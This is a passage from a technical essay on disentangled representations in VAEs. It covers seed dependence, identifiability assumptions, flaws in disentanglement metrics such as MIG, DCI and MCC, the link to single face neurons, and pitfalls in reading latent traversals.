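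Locatello and colleagues tried to predict disentanglement scores from the training settings. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. These shares depend partly on the six penalty strengths tested for each method, and the researchers point out that some methods might have done better with other strengths. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently the best across data sets and scores. A published traversal from a single run is therefore weak evidence about the method that produced it.

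Someone with enough computing power could train 50 models and keep the most disentangled one, but they would need a way to identify it. Disentanglement scores require labels, so Locatello and colleagues checked four quantities that do not: the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full VAE objective and the total correlation of the sampled codes. None reliably indicated which models were disentangled.

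They also tested whether a method and penalty strength chosen on a data set with known factors can be reused elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the setting that scored highest in one situation and compared it with a randomly chosen model in another, always with a new seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
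|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes here, so 52.7% is barely better than a coin flip. The lower row is worse partly because the scores differ on which models are disentangled. Good settings carried over from dSprites to a version with coloured shapes, but not between data sets that differed more. The 81.9% shows that settings matter and that labels from the data set at hand help in choosing them. But even with a good setting, results still depend on the random seed, and labels from another data set can't help with that.

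### Agreement between runs

In 2019 Duan and colleagues proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a way to rank models without labels. It compares models trained from different seeds and gives a high score to a model whose axes match those of the others one to one. The rotation example suggests why this could work. Apart from the order, sign and scale of the axes, there is only one disentangled code but infinitely many entangled ones, so two runs that learn entangled codes would rarely learn the same mixture.

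This reasoning assumes that the runs go wrong in different ways. If a method is consistently biased toward a mixed axis, every run could find that axis and the models would agree. The CelebA axis that ran from an elderly man to a younger woman might be an example, if age and gender are linked in the photographs and each run picks up that link. Agreement shows that the axes aren't due to chance alone, but they could still come from the wrong bias. Locatello and colleagues describe this comparison of runs only as a possible way to select stable settings.

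### A little outside information

Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from their order and scale. The factors in the rotation example are not identifiable, and most attempts to make them identifiable add information or assumptions. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) lists several sources of information that researchers have used, including changes over time, several views of the same scene, and interventions on the factors. Such information is often called weak supervision because it does not provide a label for each attribute.

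Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that a VAE can identify factors using an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or a time stamp, if the distribution of the factors changes enough with that variable. Suppose a label separates studio portraits from party snapshots. In the portraits, smile and hair brightness both have variance 1. In the snapshots, smile has variance 4 and hair brightness still has variance 1. The original axes are independent in both groups, but the covariance of the rotated axes is (var z₁ − var z₂)/2, which is 0 for the portraits and 1.5 for the snapshots. Each rotated axis has variance 2.5 in the snapshots, so their correlation there is 0.6. A model that must keep its axes independent within each group therefore can't use the rotated code, even though the label doesn't describe smiles or hair. The full proof also has to rule out bent codes, so it needs more groups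 and further conditions on the distributions.

Paired images can serve a similar purpose. Locatello and other colleagues proposed in 2020 to train on pairs that differ in only some factors, without specifying which ones. If two pictures differ by 1 in the smile alone, only one coordinate of the original code changes, while both coordinates of the rotated code change by 0.71. Training a model to explain each pair with as few changes as possible therefore favours the original axes. But if smile and hair brightness always rose together by the same amount, the pairs would favour the wrong axes, because the rotated code would need only one change (in u₂) and the original code two. Neighbouring video frames may provide reasonable pairs, since few factors change between them, but a collection of celebrity photographs doesn't come with such pairs.

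### Conditions that need no labels

Other researchers have looked for assumptions about how factors affect an image that would make the factors identifiable without supervision. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that the factors have perpendicular effects on the pixels at every point, and add a technical condition on how these effects combine. They prove that independent factors are then identifiable if at most one is Gaussian.

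The rotation example shows why the Gaussian case is a problem. Let a be the list of pixel changes caused by a small increase in the smile, and b the list for hair brightness. The rotated axes cause the changes (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. If a and b are perpendicular, multiplying these two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives

(‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared changes in a. When smile and hair brightness have equally strong effects, this is zero. The rotated axes then have perpendicular effects too, and for two Gaussian factors nothing distinguishes them from the original ones.

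Simon and colleagues also prove a version for dependent factors. It drops independence and the limit on Gaussian factors, but requires that each factor have a bounded range and that every combination of values be possible. Their example is the position of a ball on a rectangular field, which one can describe by two straight coordinates or by a distance and an angle. Every pair of straight coordinates is possible, but the greatest possible distance depends on the angle, so only the straight coordinates meet the condition.

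Simon and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The results are consistent with the theorem, which allows disentanglement under assumptions about the data. The disagreement is over whether the attributes people care about satisfy those assumptions. Smiling and ageing both change the pixels around the eyes and mouth, and there is no obvious reason for their effects to be perpendicular. Simon and colleagues answer that perpendicular effects are part of what makes something a meaningful factor. This settles the question by definition, and it may exclude some attributes that have ordinary names. The condition on combinations is also doubtful for faces, since a completely bald person cannot have a long fringe.

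In their main experiment, they trained 720 normalizing flows, which are networks that transform data reversibly, on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows consistently failed to recover the factors. Flows with an added penalty for non-perpendicular effects often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. This supports the mathematics, but the data came from functions chosen to satisfy its assumptions.

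Simon and colleagues removed the VAE's bias on images by replacing the diagonal noise of a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution, leaving the objective unchanged. The average DCI disentanglement score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 whether each axis carries one factor, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. This confirms an earlier finding by Rolínek and colleagues, who used a different replacement for the noise. It is also evidence against crediting the independent prior for disentanglement, because both models had the same prior.

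Matthes and colleagues place conditions on which pixels each factor affects, rather than on how the factors are distributed. In the strictest version, no pixel responds to more than one factor. If smiling changed only the pixels of the mouth and hair brightness only those of the hair, each rotated axis would change both regions. Requiring the decoder to keep the regions separate would therefore rule out the rotated code, even with Gaussian factors of equal strength. A weaker version, which has some further requirements, lets the regions overlap as long as neither contains the other, so it allows for shadows and partly hidden objects. Lighting is still a difficulty because it affects nearly every pixel of a face, including all those that a smile affects.

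Sharp jumps in a factor's density can also mark the axes. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that uses these jumps. Suppose that hair just below a certain brightness is rare and hair just above it is common, however much people smile. Plotted against the two factors, the density then has a cliff parallel to the smile axis. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the cliff runs diagonally and neither axis on its own shows a sharp jump. The proof guarantees only that a model can recover which interval a value falls into, such as dark or bright hair. It doesn't help with Gaussian factors, because their density is smooth.

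Barin Pacela and colleagues turned this idea into a training penalty and tested it on Shapes3D, where it achieved an average DCI disentanglement score of 80 out of 100, compared with 70 for a β-VAE. However, they tuned the random seed along with the other settings and chose the best using this score, which requires labels. Locatello and colleagues had objected to this kind of comparison because it shows that a good model exists but not how to find it without labels.

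Researchers can rarely check such assumptions on real data, so Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, studied what a model can recover when full identification isn't possible. They compare sets of observed variables, such as two regions of an image. In Shapes3D, for example, the floor's hue affects only the floor, the wall's hue affects only the wall, and the viewing angle affects both. If the process that produces the images is sufficiently nonlinear and the learned decoder uses no more connections between factors and pixels than necessary, the model separates the factors into those that affect only the floor, those that affect only the wall, and those that affect both. Factors within the same group can still be mixed.

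Adding a penalty on these connections raised FactorVAE's average DCI score on Shapes3D from 0.48 to 0.58. Most other gains were smaller, and the score on MPI3D fell from 0.68 to 0.67 for one diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. With three seeds per setting and so much variation between runs, the small differences mean little.

### A match with single neurons

If chance alone decided which axes a model learns, we would have little reason to expect the same axes in a brain. Higgins, Chang and colleagues tested for such a match in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021). They reused recordings from 159 neurons in two macaques that had looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons were in AM, one of several patches of the inferotemporal cortex that respond mainly to faces. They trained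 β-VAEs without labels on mirror images of the photographs, then compared each neuron's firing rate with the models' values on each axis.

To compute the alignment score, they predicted each neuron's responses as a weighted sum of the axes. The score is high if one axis gets nearly all the weight and low if many axes contribute equally. As a ceiling, they scored small groups of real neurons against the full set of 159. This ceiling was below the maximum of 1 because several neurons often responded to similar things. The scores of the 51 β-VAEs did not differ reliably from the ceiling. They were higher than the scores of ordinary VAEs, plain autoencoders, PCA, networks trained to classify faces, and a largely hand-built model of faces that had previously explained these neurons best.

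Higgins and colleagues addressed the rotation problem more directly with a further control. They created artificial neurons, each a randomly weighted average of all 159 real ones, and repeated the comparison. The scores fell sharply, so the model's axes match individual neurons better than they match mixtures. Comparing the total information in model and brain could not have shown this. But the mixtures were extreme, because each one blended the whole population. Rotating pairs of neurons by 45 degrees would have been a finer test.

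The study also provides some evidence that agreement between runs is a useful way to select models. Among 400 β-VAEs with 40 values of β, models with higher UDR scores, which measure this agreement without using neural data, were also better aligned with the monkeys' neurons (r = 0.96). A relationship remained among models with the same β.

The match covers only part of the neurons' activity. The β-VAE used for the illustrations had just 11 informative axes, and Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that so few can't describe the full variety of faces. The hand-built model explains more of the population's activity when it uses all of its dimensions. A single β-VAE axis explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of that model together for only about 10% of the neurons. The photographs were also unusually uniform: grey, frontal, evenly lit and without strong expressions. The alignment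 score doesn't drop if one axis predicts many neurons, so "one-to-one" is a slight overstatement, though a separate measure found that different neurons tended to match different axes.

The result is compatible with the theorem. Brains and β-VAEs may have similar biases, or the photographs may have a structure that leads both to similar axes. Neither explanation guarantees that people have names for those axes. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024), a related model did well at predicting human brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and raters could interpret most of its axes. But each point in an fMRI scan pools the activity of many neurons, so this method can't show whether single neurons match single axes.

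### Directions are easier to recover than axes

Rotating a model's latent space can leave none of its axes meaningful while preserving the meaningful directions. López and Triesch (2026) illustrate this in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, a study of facial attractiveness. They trained 12 ordinary VAEs with 128 latent axes each, using three random seeds for each of four sets of face photographs. They then encoded 597 new faces that people had rated for attractiveness. In each model they computed an attribute vector, here the direction in which the ratings rose most consistently.

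Before comparing these directions, López and Triesch rotated and reflected the codes so that the same faces lay as close together as possible in all 12 models. This step removes the ambiguity in the smile and hair example. The directions from different models then had an average cosine similarity of 0.833, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they shuffled the ratings among the faces, the similarity was still 0.632, because the aligned codes share much of their overall structure. The evidence for a shared attractiveness direction is therefore the difference between these two numbers.

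A prediction test gives clearer support. Within a single model, predictions based on the direction had a correlation of 0.534 with the ratings of faces that had not been used to find it. A direction taken from a model trained on a different set of photographs did almost as well, at 0.516. So the models arranged faces similarly with respect to attractiveness, although they were trained without attractiveness labels. But finding the direction required the ratings, and the alignment prevents any conclusion about individual axes. A correlation of about 0.53 also accounts for only 28% of the variance in the ratings, and it doesn't establish what people respond to when they call a face attractive.

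Researchers who study language models face the same problem with sparse autoencoders. These networks represent a larger model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, and people then try to name the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such networks on the same data and changed only the seed. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Networks with a fixed number of active features per input (TopK) varied more between seeds than an older type that only penalizes activity. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, draw an explicit parallel with the impossibility result, because each design rests on an assumption about how concepts are arranged inside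 the model and tends to miss concepts arranged differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that vary are not simply noise, since they often belong to a small set of directions that every run recovers as a whole but divides into individual features differently. Each unstable feature contributed little by itself, and the stable ones carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions.

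## Do disentanglement scores measure the right property?

Researchers usually compare disentangled codes using a score from 0 to 1, but the common scores measure different properties and can rank the same two models in opposite orders. These scores are fairly recent. Eastwood and Williams (2018) noted in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* that visual inspection was still the standard way to evaluate such codes.

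Locatello and colleagues calculated seven scores for their 14,000 models and sorted the scores into two families. The first family measures how the code responds when a known factor is fixed or changed. The second builds a table relating every axis of the code to every factor, then condenses it into one number.

### Fixing a factor and watching the code

Higgins and colleagues proposed the BetaVAE score together with the β-VAE. A program picks a factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that have the same size but otherwise differ at random. It encodes both images in each pair, takes the absolute difference between their codes on each axis, and averages these differences over many pairs. A linear classifier then tries to identify the shared factor from the averages, and its accuracy is the score. If one axis encodes only size, its average difference is zero whenever the paired images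 have the same size, which makes size easy to identify.

Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that got 100% on this test while ignoring one of the factors. On dSprites, it had learned horizontal position, vertical position and size, but not orientation. (The test left out shape.) If none of the three axes had a difference of zero, the classifier could identify orientation as the shared factor by elimination. The classifier can also combine axes, so rotating the code barely changes the score. In *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), an artificial code that had been rotated had a BetaVAE score of 0.96, against 0.34 for a random one.

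Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to avoid both problems. All images in a batch share the value of one factor. The program divides each axis by its usual standard deviation and finds the axis that varies least within the batch. After thousands of batches, it assigns each axis to the factor that was most often shared when that axis varied least. The score is how often this assignment identifies the shared factor. The model that ignored orientation would get about 75%, because none of its axes would be assigned to orientation. The rotated code in *Enriching Disentanglement* scored 0.34, about the same as the random code.

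The FactorVAE score depends only on which axis varies least when one factor is held fixed, so it can miss moderate entanglement. Suppose that size and position are independent and each has a variance of 1. One axis holds size plus 0.3 times position, and another holds position plus 0.3 times size. Among images of the same size, the mostly-size axis keeps 8% of its usual variance and the mostly-position axis keeps 92%. The axis that mostly holds the fixed factor will nearly always vary least, so the score will be close to 1 even though each axis mixes both factors.

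The interventional robustness score, which Suter and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how much the value on an axis changes when the axis's own factor stays the same. To test a size axis, one fixes the size, changes the other factors and records the largest shift along the axis. One then averages this shift over all sizes, divides it by the largest shift when size can change too, and subtracts the result from 1. Because the score uses the largest shift, a single combination of factors that moves the value far can lower the score considerably.

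### Summarising a table of axes and factors

The other scores need only a collection of images with known factor values. They differ in how they fill the table and in what they compare.

| Score | Entry for an axis and a factor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | mutual information | between axes, for each factor |
| SAP | accuracy when predicting the factor from that axis alone | between axes, for each factor |
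| DCI completeness | importance of the axis when a model predicts the factor from the whole code | between axes, for each factor |
| DCI disentanglement | the same importance | between factors, for each axis |
| Modularity | mutual information | between factors, for each axis |

MIG and SAP compare axes for each factor, so they measure compactness (one axis per factor). Researchers routinely report them as disentanglement scores, but testing disentanglement (one factor per axis) requires comparing factors for each axis.

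Chen and colleagues defined MIG as follows. Let v₁ to v_K be the known factors and zⱼ the value on axis j. H(vₖ) is the entropy of factor k, the amount of information needed to specify its value, and j(k) is the axis that carries the most information about it. Then

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_j(k); vₖ) − max I(zⱼ; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

where the maximum is over all axes other than j(k). Consider an example in which size and position each have four equally likely values, so each has an entropy of 2 bits.

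| Factor | Best axis | Second-best axis | Gap divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.8 bits | 0.2 bits | (1.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80 |
| Position | 1.5 bits | 1.4 bits | (1.5 − 1.4)/2 = 0.05 |

MIG is the average of the two gaps, (0.80 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425. Position contributes almost nothing because two axes carry nearly the same amount of information about it. The result would be the same whether those axes carried only position or mixed position with size. Chen and colleagues intended a small gap in both cases, since they considered it unnecessary for further axes to carry a factor that one axis already represents reliably.

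MIG can also be high for an entangled code. If size s and position p are whole numbers from 0 to 9, one axis with the value 10s + p determines both. If the other axes carry no information about either factor, the gap is as large as possible for both and MIG is 1, even though that one axis mixes them.

In practice, the result depends on how one estimates the information. Locatello and colleagues divide each axis into 20 intervals. For 10s + p, each interval would cover five numbers, which identifies s but only narrows p to below 5 or not. This gives 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to determine p, so MIG would fall to 0.65.

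### Why DCI tolerates duplicates

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, the three properties that Eastwood and Williams measure separately. To calculate the disentanglement part, one trains a model to predict each factor from the whole code and records how much it relies on each axis. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of axis i for factor j. Dividing each entry by the total for its axis gives shares that add up to 1:

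pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ.

The score of an axis is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, with logarithms to base K, the number of factors:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ.

It is 1 if the axis matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is a weighted average,

DCI disentanglement = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ,

in which the weight ρᵢ is the axis's share of all the importance in the table. This keeps inactive axes from affecting the result. The modularity score, by contrast, is an unweighted average, so an axis that carries almost no information counts as much as any other.

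Now suppose that two axes both hold the size and a third holds the position. A predictor might rely equally on the two copies:

| | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Axis 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Axis 3 | 0 | 1 |

DCI disentanglement is 1 because each axis matters for only one factor. DCI completeness applies the same formula to the columns, one per factor. Position scores 1, but size scores 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37 because it is split equally between two of the three axes, so the average is 0.68. MIG is 0.5, the average of a gap of 1 for position and 0 for size. DCI disentanglement is the right measure if each axis should respond to at most one factor, while completeness and MIG are the right measures if each factor should have only one axis.

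*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) requires a score to be high for every code that is disentangled by definition and low for every entangled one. The paper concludes that most common scores don't meet these two basic requirements. If disentangled means one factor per axis, MIG fails both, because it is only 0.5 for the duplicated code, which is disentangled, and 1 for the single number 10s + p, which is entangled.

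A less obvious problem with DCI is that the same mixture gets a higher score when there are more factors. If an axis matters equally for two factors and for no others, Dᵢ is 0 when those are the only factors, 0.57 when there are five and 0.70 when there are ten. Scores from data sets with different numbers of factors are therefore not directly comparable.

### Similar pictures with opposite scores

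Locatello and colleagues give an example of two trained models whose traversals on Shapes3D look about equally disentangled.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE is twice as good as the DIP-VAE-I by MIG, but worse by DCI. Locatello and colleagues think the DIP-VAE-I may even look slightly better, because the object's shape, which should stay constant, changes a little along one axis of the FactorVAE.

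I think the mistake is reading MIG as a measure of how well each axis isolates a single factor, and that neither the picture nor the score is at fault.

If DIP-VAE-I spreads some factors over several axes, one would expect a high DCI score and a low MIG. Each of those axes could look clean in a traversal, and a viewer would have to compare the rows to notice that two of them change the same factor.

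A traversal also shows what the decoder does with a few chosen codes, whereas these scores measure how the encoder represents thousands of images. A traversal in which only one factor changes therefore can't rule out that the encoder also responds to other factors.

Across all their models, Locatello and colleagues found that most scores agreed well on dSprites and some of its variants but only mildly on other data sets. Modularity was the main exception. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how the table behind each score is computed. When they applied the different summaries to the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely, as expected, since all three measure compactness. With its own table, however, MIG agreed better with DCI disentanglement than with SAP. For one Shapes3D model, object colour and size appeared to be the most entangled factors in the importance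 table, but viewing angle and wall colour did when mutual information was used.

They recommend the DCI summary, ideally with both kinds of table. Repeated calculations ranked the models similarly with 10,000 labelled images, but much less consistently with 100. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of these scores, also finds little correlation between them and advises measuring each property separately.

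### Testing the scores on codes with known flaws

When a trained model gets a surprising score, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the model or the metric. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, avoided this problem by not training an encoder. They drew random factor values and calculated the codes from them with fixed formulas, so they knew exactly how each code related to the factors. Most tests used five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds.

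They concentrated on DCI disentanglement and two scores common in identifiability research. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different axis to maximize the average absolute correlation. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a model can predict from the whole code. Of the 62 papers they found on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

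**Correlated factors.** MCC can be high for an entangled code if the factors are correlated. Let one axis hold the smile plus c times hair brightness, and another hair brightness plus c times the smile, where both factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The correlation between each axis and its main factor is

(1 + cρ) / √(1 + c² + 2cρ).

With c = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the mixture is the same. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled codes. DCI did not give entangled codes high scores, but it was close to zero for almost any thorough mixture, even one from which a weighted sum could recover every factor. Joshi and colleagues count that as a false negative, but it is one only if the aim is to recover the factors with a linear map, since the axes themselves are entangled.

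MIG has the opposite problem. For a code with one perfect axis per factor, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation between the factors rose from 0 to 0.99. For example, if two yes/no attributes each apply to half of the images and agree in 90% of them, each axis of a perfect code carries 1 bit about its own attribute and 0.53 bits about the other, because one attribute helps predict the other. MIG is therefore only 0.47.

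Joshi and colleagues also tested codes that keep some factors perfectly and drop the rest. They prove that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 for such codes as the number of samples grows. Nothing in the code predicts the lost factors, so they have almost no importance and contribute almost nothing to the weighted average. The paper's overview reports a perfect score for a code that lost nine out of ten factors. DCI informativeness would reveal the loss, because it measures how well the code predicts each factor, but many papers report only the disentanglement part.

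This conflicts with the paper's later account of the simulations, which describes DCI as declining steadily as factors disappear. The software may explain the difference. Scikit-learn, the library that Locatello and colleagues used, rescales its boosted trees' importances to sum to 1 for each factor, even when the predictions are no better than guessing. If only one axis is left, that axis gets an importance of 1 for all ten factors, and DCI disentanglement is 0. Without the rescaling, the same code scores 1.

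MCC does not have this ambiguity. It was 1 in the simulations regardless of how many factors were missing, because it averaged over only the factors that could be paired with an axis.

DCI overrated linear mixtures when the code had more axes than there were factors. Its average rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 axes per factor to 0.80 with ten, although every axis was still a mixture. A likely reason is that among many random mixtures, a few happen to be dominated by one factor, and the predictor relies on those. Simple duplicates of axes did not distort any of the three main scores.

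MCC was too strict in another case, where a code used several axes for one factor. For example, a code can represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which determine the angle only together. MCC was about 0.85 for such codes and fell to 0.65 when each factor was spread over ten axes. DCI stayed near 1, as it should, because each axis still carried only one factor.

**Random codes.** A code of pure noise should score about zero, but MCC gave one a score of 0.83 when there were half as many axes as samples. With few samples, some axis will correlate with any given factor by chance, and MCC picks out the best matches. For m axes and n samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that the average score of a random code is at least roughly

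√(2 log m / n).

They conclude that MCC is unreliable once m/n exceeds about 0.1, but their own formula suggests that the ratio alone doesn't determine the inflation. It gives a chance-level MCC of 0.48 for 10 axes and 20 samples, but only 0.08 for 1,000 axes and 2,000 samples, which have the same ratio. For 10 axes and 10,000 images, as in Locatello and colleagues' evaluations, it gives 0.02, so chance matches are a minor concern there. DCI was moderately inflated in small samples, while R² stayed near zero throughout. However, R² can't serve as a disentanglement score, because it doesn't distinguish a disentangled code from a rotated one.

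These tests show that the scores can fail, but they don't measure how often this happens with trained models. Joshi and colleagues didn't test codes with random noise, which a VAE's encoder adds, or categorical factors, such as shape in dSprites. They advise researchers to report a model's score alongside the score of a random code of the same size.

### When one factor causes another

Factors are especially likely to be correlated when one causes another, as age causes grey hair. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a code with three axes in which one factor has its own axis and two causally related factors remain mixed on the other two. It states that MCC would reach its maximum of 1. By the formula above, MCC reaches 1 only if the correlation is perfect, but it can come close enough for the entanglement to go unnoticed.

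Simulations by Yao and colleagues show a similar problem with R². One model had learned a code for a single factor, which it predicted with an R² of 0.998. The code also predicted two other factors, with an R² of 0.75 and 0.80, because they were causally related to the first. When the researchers deliberately mixed those two factors into the code, the R² for those factors fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so by this measure the code looked less entangled than before.

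Yao and colleagues propose an alternative score, T-MEX, based on conditional independence tests. For each axis and factor, it tests whether the axis still carries information about the factor once all the other factors are known. An axis for grey hair is correlated with age, but among people with equally grey hair it should carry no further information about age. T-MEX counts the results that differ from the intended pattern, so lower is better. Over 50 simulated data sets, it averaged 0.12 for the clean code and 2.00 for the mixed one, so it detected both unwanted factors every time.

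T-MEX depends on the quality of its statistical tests, and Joshi and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably detect missing factors. It also requires values for all the other factors, which makes it hard to apply to photographs.

### What face labels can replace

Researchers can't calculate a full disentanglement score for photographs of faces because nobody has a complete list of the factors. Chen and colleagues note that researchers can still calculate MIG for the known factors, and give portraits as an example. But they reported MIG only for dSprites and computer-generated faces, and showed traversals for CelebA. For the generated faces, they scored two head angles and the lighting, and treated the 50 identities as noise.

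An incomplete list of labelled factors can support a claim about compactness much better than a claim about disentanglement. All the axes are available, so the smiling label is enough to check whether smiling sits on one axis (compactness). Checking whether an axis carries only smiling (disentanglement) requires comparing all the factors, and CelebA has labels for only some of them.

In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) present a tool that calculates MIG, DCI and SAP from whatever labels the user has. They applied it to codes for heart recordings from UK Biobank, a large medical database. The codes for electrocardiograms concentrated information about the PQ interval, a timing measurement of the heartbeat, on fewer axes than the codes for heart scans did. The PQ interval label is enough to show this, but it can't show what other information those axes carry.

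DCI could give high scores to two axes of Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE for CelebA that each mix two features. One axis changes both smile and shadow. Lighting has no label, so if the shadow came from the lighting, the axis could get a perfect score of 1 for encoding only the smile. The other axis mixes moustache and glasses, which are both labelled, but DCI would still give it 0.81 if it mattered equally for these two attributes and for none of the other 38.

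Scores that fix a factor are no easier to apply. Researchers can select photographs with the same label, but the other factors won't vary freely among them. For example, nearly everyone with a moustache is a man, so an axis for gender would also be almost constant in a batch of people with moustaches. Such correlations between attributes also lower MIG, even for a code that represents each attribute perfectly.

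Label errors limit MIG further. In Wu and colleagues' audit, the two annotators disagreed about 14% of the time when judging whether a face was smiling. If an axis exactly matched one annotator's judgements, the labels came from the other, and half of the faces were smiling, the axis would carry only about 0.41 bits out of 1 about the label. Its contribution to MIG could therefore be no higher than 0.41.

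CelebA labels can still show that an axis is unrelated to a labelled attribute that someone claims it controls, or that it also tracks another labelled attribute, but they can't show that it tracks nothing else. Kim and Mnih concluded in 2018 that looking at traversals was the only viable option for data without known factors, even though they considered it too subjective and time-consuming for comparing methods reliably.

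## What can a person learn from a latent traversal?

A latent traversal shows how moving along one axis changes one starting image. If only the wall's colour changes across the row of images, the axis controls wall colour, at least for that starting image. The row doesn't show whether the axis has the same effect on other images or in combination with other axes, and its appearance also depends on choices the viewer can't see.

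### Making a traversal

The procedure is simple:

1. Encode a starting image and take the mean of the distribution that the encoder gives for it. Alternatively, draw a code at random from the prior.
2. Choose an axis and a list of values, such as −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3.
3. For each value, set the chosen axis to it, leave the other coordinates as they are, and decode the result.
4. Lay the decoded images side by side, then repeat with the next axis.

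The rows of images in a latent traversal can contain information that statistics on the code miss. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) rotated the axes of a Shapes3D code that had separate axes for wall colour and floor colour. Total correlation can't distinguish the original code from the rotated one, but a viewer can, because the wall and floor change colour together in each row from the rotated code.

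The range of values matters because values beyond ±3 are very rare under the prior. The decoder gets few codes near ±3 in training, so the pictures at the ends of a row from −3 to 3 may be more extreme than almost anything in the data. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, recommend centring the range on the starting image's own value. The width can then be the same for every axis or a multiple of the encoder's standard deviation. They found that both options identified active axes better than one fixed range for all images. A drawback of the second option is that the most precise axes get the shortest rows. At three standard deviations, an axis with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves by only 0.3 in each direction, while a pure noise axis moves by 3.

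Large steps in a traversal can hide a change completely. Suppose an axis rotates a square through a full circle as its value goes from −3 to 3. A step of 1.5 gives five pictures, each rotated 90 degrees from the last, and they all look identical because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. A step of 0.6 gives eleven pictures, each rotated 36 degrees from the last, which makes the rotation obvious. Researchers have used steps of both 1.5 and 0.6.

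The person presenting a traversal also chooses which axes and which trained model to show. If a method produces a clean smile axis in one run out of ten, a person who trains 20 models has an 88% chance of getting at least one model with such an axis.

### Rows in which nothing changes

Some rows consist of nearly identical pictures because the axis holds only noise and the decoder has learned to ignore it.

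Lang and colleagues identify such axes without looking at pictures. They call an axis informative if its average contribution to the KL penalty is well above zero. In one 15-axis model of handwritten digits, the contribution averaged about 8 for seven axes and about 0.003 for the other eight.

Leaving out unused axes does no harm, but readers need to know how many informative axes are also missing. For CelebA, Lang and colleagues show example rows for five informative axes and one unused axis, although one of their runs had 14 informative axes.

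### Two axes that act together

A row of identical pictures doesn't prove that an axis is unused. Suppose that two axes of a face code determine the width of a smile, measured from the average width:

w = z₂(1 + z₃).

| | z₂ = −1 | z₂ = 0 | z₂ = 1 | z₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₃ = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₃ = 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| z₃ = 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A traversal of z₃ changes nothing if the starting image has z₂ = 0, so z₃ looks unused. Likewise, z₂ looks unused if the starting image has z₃ = −1. If the image has both values, neither axis appears to do anything, although together they control the whole smile. Both values are ordinary, since zero is the centre of the prior and a natural starting point, and −1 is only one standard deviation away. Real face models could easily have axes like z₃. For example, an axis for the tint of a person's glasses would have no effect on a face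 without glasses.

Traversals from several starting images would show that both axes matter, but not how they combine. From z₂ = 1 and z₃ = 0, raising either axis alone by 1 increases the width by 1. Raising both by 1 increases the width by 3, from 1 to 4, which is 1 more than the two separate increases added together. This extra 1 is the interaction between the axes, and it appears only when both change.

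A grid of pictures that varies one axis across and the other down would reveal this interaction, but checking every pair takes many pictures. For ten axes with seven values each, ordinary traversals from one starting image need 70 pictures, grids for all 45 pairs need 2,205, and all combinations of the ten axes need about 282 million.

### When the order of two edits matters

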